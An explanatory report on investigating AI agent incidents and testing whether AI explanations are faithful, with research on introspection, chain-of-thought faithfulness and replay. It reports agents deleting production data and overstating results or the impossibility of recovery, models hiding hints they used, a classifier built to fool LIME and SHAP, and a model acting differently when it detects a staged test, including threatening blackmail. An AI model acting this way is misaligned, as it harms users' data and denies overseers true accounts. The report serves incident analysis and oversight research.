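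The study applies to only part of what happened at Replit. The agent's invented data and false test results overstated its success, as in the experiment. But its claim about rollback overstated the failure, and the benchmark has no task that tests for this. Researchers could easily add one by giving an agent a recoverable data loss and checking whether it looks for a backup before declaring the data gone.

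### What an investigator of an agent incident needs

In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further case, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public records of agent-related events since 2022. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this percentage reflects which events people disclose and does not measure how risky agents are in use.

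The three reporting laws compared earlier would almost certainly not have required anyone to report the Replit or PocketOS deletions, so the public learned of both from customers' posts. Such posts seldom contain enough information to establish a cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as being at an early stage, and mentions work that uses language models to infer causes from incident reports. If a report consists mostly of an agent's "confession", that method will repeat the agent's explanation.

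*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes sorting causes into three groups. *System factors* are training and design choices that stay the same wherever people use the agent. *Contextual factors* are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task or a tool with more access than the task needs. *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. At PocketOS, the agent's "confession" dealt almost entirely with cognitive errors. It did not mention the token's excessive access or the missing 48-hour delay, both of which people could fix within days.

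To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and tool information, and to give investigators access on request. For PocketOS, this would mean the following records.

| Record | Question it would answer | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including built-in instructions and project rules | Did anyone ask for a deletion, and what had the agent been told not to do? | Cursor and PocketOS |
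| Tool calls and their results | How did the agent find the token, and what did it check first? | Cursor |
| Reasoning written before the command | Did it treat the volume as part of staging? | Cursor or Anthropic |
| Permissions | What could the token do, and who created it? | Railway and PocketOS |
| Versions of the model and the editor | Which software has to change? | Cursor and Anthropic |
| Timestamps and the state of the backups | When did each party know the data were recoverable? | Railway |

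After the Tempe crash, investigators could get nearly all the decisive records from Uber. Here, four companies would each hold some of the records, and each could truthfully say that its own records don't explain the deletion. Someone needs the authority to collect all the records, or the customer needs a contract that gives access to them.

An investigator of an agent has one advantage over an investigator of a car crash. With the full conversation and the same model version, she could replay the moment before the command a thousand times, in a copy of the system with no real data, and count how often the agent deletes the volume. She could then narrow the token's permissions or reword a rule and count again. These counts would be much better evidence about the cause than the agent's answer to a single question. She can do this only if the developer keeps old versions of the model available.

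The logs also contain secrets. A complete record of the PocketOS session would include the token, and records of other sessions may hold customers' personal data. Investigators therefore need a protected copy of the full logs, and the public needs a redacted one.

Repairing the damage can destroy evidence too. According to the Replit guide that The Stack quoted, a rollback also reverts the conversation with the agent. A user who restores a deleted database this way could erase what the agent wrote about deleting it, unless Replit keeps a separate copy. Under the 1968 road convention, drivers should leave the traces of a serious crash undisturbed. A platform could similarly save the log before it restores anything.

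## Experiments on whether AI explanations match what the system did

The PocketOS agent's "confession" was a *post-hoc explanation*, a reason for a system's action given afterwards by the system or by a tool that analyses it. A *faithful explanation* reports the factors that produced the action. A false explanation may be as fluent and detailed as a true one, so readers can't judge faithfulness from the text alone, but researchers can test it because they control the system's inputs and can run the system again.

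### The basic test

To test an explanation, researchers change one factor in the input, see whether the behaviour changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions that factor.

Suppose a language model must choose which of two callers with chest pain gets the only available ambulance. Caller A is 45, and her pain began ten minutes ago. Caller B is 70, and his began an hour ago. The model picks caller A and explains that her pain is more recent. A researcher asks the same question 100 times, swaps the two ages for another 100 runs, then restores the ages and swaps the starting times. The results below are invented.

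| Version of the question | Runs in which the model picks caller A |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 |
| Ages swapped | 15 of 100 |
| Starting times swapped | 88 of 100 |

Age decides most of the choices, and the starting time makes almost no difference. If nearly every explanation mentions the starting time and hardly any mention age, the explanations don't give the real reason for the choices. Sending the ambulance to caller A might still be the right decision.

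The researcher needs many runs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. With a single run of each version, she could mistake random variation for an effect of age.

### Heat maps of what an image network detected

Researchers had already found unfaithful explanations in tools for image networks. A *saliency map* is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. After a crash, an investigator might want one for the camera frame in which the software mistook a pedestrian for a vehicle.

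In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map after each layer. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely.

Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM barely changed. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which are simpler methods, passed the test. Other methods fell in between. In their maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible long after the maps' values had stopped matching the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without learning anything, produces very similar pictures.

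A map that traces a pedestrian's outline may therefore come from a method that would trace the same outline for an untrained network. Such a map would look convincing in a crash report, but it could not explain why the software had classified her as a vehicle.

Other researchers argued that the test's results depend on the images used, and guided backpropagation passed their revised version, according to Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the original idea to object detectors, networks that find objects such as people and cars in a scene. They randomised the weights and rated how visibly the maps changed, giving higher scores for more change. One detector, EfficientDet-D0, scored 7 with all four explanation methods. An older one, Faster R-CNN, scored 1 with two of the methods and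 5 with the other two.

The ratings covered only 15 detections and were made by eye, so the scores are rough. But they suggest that an investigator can't rely on a method's general reputation and should repeat the check on the detector that was in the car. Even a good map covers only one image, so it could not have revealed that, over several seconds, Uber's software in Tempe discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history.

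### Explanation tools that a company could deceive

LIME and SHAP are two popular tools for explaining a single decision. They make many altered copies of the input, record how the output changes, and fit a simple formula that estimates how much each factor contributed. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies look different from real data, so software can learn to tell them apart. They built a classifier of this form:

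e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased rule the owner wants to use, and ψ is a harmless rule for the explanation tool to find. In one test on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, f predicted reoffending from race alone, while ψ used a made-up factor unrelated to race.

LIME ranked the made-up factor as most important for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 per cent. The classifier built to fool LIME still made exactly the same racist decisions about real defendants, and the one built to fool SHAP made the same decisions 91 per cent of the time.

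A tool of this kind would explain why a detector missed a pedestrian by blanking out parts of the camera image and running the detector again. A dishonest company could train its software to recognise such images and handle them differently. An honest company could have a similar problem by accident, because a detector that wasn't trained on images with missing patches may react to them oddly. In both cases the explanation would describe how the software handles artificial images rather than how it handled the pedestrian. An investigator should therefore ask for the software and the original frames as well as the company's explanation.

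### Hints that language models follow without mentioning

Language models explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which makes the basic test easier to run. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features planted in a prompt could sway a model's answers without appearing in its stated reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a prompt containing multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but generally gave other reasons for their choices.

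Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt and looked at cases where the models used them. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left the hint out of their reasoning. According to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), they mentioned some types of hint only 25 per cent of the time.

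Young ran a larger test of this kind on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 exam questions, each paired with misleading hints. The hints included a professor's preference for a wrong answer and leaked material that gave one. The models gave the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 cases. Young then searched the models' thinking text and the answers a user would read for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

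| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Results varied greatly by model and also by type of hint. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its thinking text in 19.6 per cent of cases, and Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7 per cent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a word related to the hint. When models followed the professor, they mentioned the hint in both the thinking text and the answer in 58.8 per cent of cases, but when they used improperly obtained information, most left it out of the answer.

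The word search misses paraphrases, and some of the words, such as "pattern" and "source", can appear for unrelated reasons. The definition of a case is also broad enough that some cases in the last row may be ordinary errors. On a question with four options, a model that simply makes a mistake will pick the hinted wrong answer about a third of the time.

A study's design can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of model. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's study. The likely reasons it gives for the gap are its more explicit hints, its broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model since the earlier study. A company that quotes a single faithfulness rate for its model after an incident therefore tells people little unless it also describes the test.

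As the table shows, the thinking text contained evidence of the hint far more often than the answer did, so investigators should ask for both. However, newer models show less of their reasoning, so investigators have less text to check.

### Arithmetic that a model describes wrongly

A model can also give an unfaithful explanation when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the calculations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that roughly estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit precisely, which the model combined to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

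The model's answer was right and its explanation described a valid method, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that it had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. Software that learned to explain driving from drivers' statements might likewise write that it braked because it saw a child, even if something else had triggered the brakes.

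In another test, Claude had to work out the cosine of a large number. It sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. This is weaker evidence, because their method captured only a fraction of the model's processing and could have missed the calculation. The method was also slow, taking a person several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words at the time. An investigator could use it to examine one decisive moment, but could hardly use it on a week of an agent's logs.

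*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 1977 argument by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people, too, often lack direct access to what drives their judgments, and base their explanations on general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Investigators already check a driver's statement against skid marks and video, and an AI system's explanation needs at least as much checking.

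### Training models to confess

OpenAI tried to train a model to report its own faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted could lower its reward for the original answer. They hoped that admitting a fault would then be the easiest way to earn the honesty reward.

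In tests for misconduct such as inventing facts or gaming a task's scoring, the model often but not always confessed, and training improved its honesty only modestly. A confession will also miss faults that the model doesn't recognise as faults. A model that misunderstood an instruction can honestly report that it complied.

A confession of this kind is better evidence than the one from PocketOS, because training rewarded the model for honesty in this kind of report. It could also help reveal failed steps like those that agents left out of their reports in the upward-deception study. But it mainly addresses whether the model broke a rule. Researchers can reward a model for admitting that it ran a forbidden command because they can confirm this in a log. The log is much less likely to show why the model ran the command, so they have no easy way to reward a true reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues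 (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, suggest that training models to report internal information accurately may also make their explanations more faithful, which remains to be tested.

### Whether models can report their own internal states

An agent can truthfully report why it acted only if it has some access to the process that produced the action. Several groups have tested for this access by changing something inside a model and checking whether the model detects the change.

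Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called *concept injection*. While a model processes text, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

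At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, though a guess would almost never be right. Lindsey warns that the models also often added details nobody could verify.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text. This is good evidence that the model has some real access to that state, but it also shows that a model can sincerely claim an intention that somebody else planted.

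Some models may be able to report more than they normally do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detected 10.8 per cent of injections at one setting and never reported one that hadn't happened. When the researchers disabled the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent, with false alarms in 7.3 per cent of runs. They suspect that training teaches models to deny having thoughts and that this suppresses correct reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent just by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

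*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported a clear negative result. Across more than 78,000 measurements, Ferrara either altered the activations of eight open models or only pretended to, and asked the models whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by the probability that a model rated a change as more likely when the alteration was real than when it was a sham. The models scored 0.5007, where guessing would score 0.5.

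The models' activations contained information about whether a change was real or sham. A simple statistical tool used them to distinguish the two with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another. Ferrara also tested a model trained specifically to report such changes, and it classified all 200 trials correctly.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, while the studies with positive results used larger ones, and the prompts and alterations also differed. The studies suggest that models can learn to report some internal events, but that an investigator shouldn't assume a model without that training can. Reading a model's activations looks more promising than asking it, if the developer still has the model and lets someone examine it.

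Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) may explain why access is patchy. The researchers found a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report on and reason with. The set holds only dozens of concepts at once, and more than 90% of the model's internal activity is outside it. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this set. Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish, because its report and its writing relied on different parts of the network. If an agent's harmful command came from automatic processing outside this set, its explanation might be wrong even if training had made it honest.

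### Why an imperfect explanation can still help

Most of these experiments look for failures. Mayne and colleagues instead measured how much an explanation helps. They argued that a faithful explanation should make it easier to predict what a model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is

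gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some special access to their own reasoning. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an earlier study on judgments about language in which similarity between models largely explained such an advantage. Since Mayne and colleagues compared each model only with models from other families, similarity might explain part of their result too, though an investigator can use a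 helpful explanation either way.

The results were worst for forced choices. On dilemmas in which a car must hit one group of people or another, the average gain was 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for questions about diabetes. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

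The stated principle predicts that the car would go straight both times, so gender appears to have been the real factor. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain a single reversal. But anyone who trusted GPT-5.2's explanation would have expected the opposite of what it did next. Across the models listed, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every predictor.

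Such error rates are too high for an explanation to serve as proof, but they are acceptable in a lead that someone will check. Explanations are easy to produce, and an investigator can use one that names a specific factor to decide where to look in the logs. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes this role in Molly's case, where investigators would use the car's explanations as clues.

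Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, go further and propose that a car should store an explanation with each action as it drives. The advantage is that knowledge of a crash can't influence an explanation stored beforehand. But their case study, a collision between two cars turning left, is imaginary and doesn't test whether the stored explanation would be true. They expect such records to help inspectors decide whom to blame. An unfaithful stored explanation could do more harm in that role than one written later, since people tend to trust a record made at the time.

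### Checking an explanation by replay

An investigator can apply the basic test to a real incident if she has the software version that was running and the inputs it received, which depends on what the company stored. She would proceed as follows:

1. Run the software on the recorded inputs without changing anything, and confirm that it repeats the original action.
2. Write down what the explanation predicts. If it names a factor as the cause, removing that factor should change the action.
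3. Change only that factor, run the software again and compare.
4. Repeat this with factors that the explanation left out.

Suppose someone explains the Tempe crash by the software's failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian. An investigator could test this explanation by replaying the sensor data with her class fixed as "pedestrian" and checking whether the car brakes in time. But the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its class changed, so fixing her class would also preserve her tracking history. The replay therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of the classification.

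She would need another replay in which the class still changes, as it did that night, but the software keeps the history. If the car brakes in time in both replays, the lost history was the decisive fault, and the explanation is misleading. If it brakes only when the class is fixed, the correct class mattered too.

Testing one factor at a time can also miss two faults that are each enough to prevent the car from braking. Correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear to be a cause. Testing combinations addresses this, but each added on/off factor doubles the number of versions, so ten factors give 1,024.

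Recorded inputs are valid only until the replayed software acts differently from the original. If the replayed car brakes four seconds before impact, the later camera images still show the view from a car that kept going. Replay can therefore show that changing a factor would have led the car to brake. To find out whether braking would have prevented the crash, the investigator needs a simulation, which requires further assumptions about how the car and the pedestrian would have moved.

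Altered inputs must also be realistic. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method for changing one fact at a time produced medically inconsistent patient cases. Pasting a pedestrian into a camera image can likewise leave edges or shadows that no real scene has. Slack and colleagues showed that software can behave very differently on artificial data than on real data. Real recordings, where they exist, avoid this problem. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route so often that an investigator could have looked for trips on which someone else crossed there. But real scenes differ from each other in more than one respect, which makes it harder to isolate the cause of the system's behavior.

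Language-model agents also vary from run to run, so a few replays can miss rare behaviour. If an agent deletes the data in 3 per cent of runs, 100 replays have about a 5 per cent chance of including no deletion (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The original deletion would then look inexplicable, although the agent was capable of it.

An agent may also behave better in a replay because it detects that the situation is staged. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, and it never blackmailed anyone. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its internal activity before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An investigator who replays a deletion in an obviously artificial copy of a company's systems could therefore see the agent leave the data alone and wrongly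 conclude that the original deletion was a fluke.
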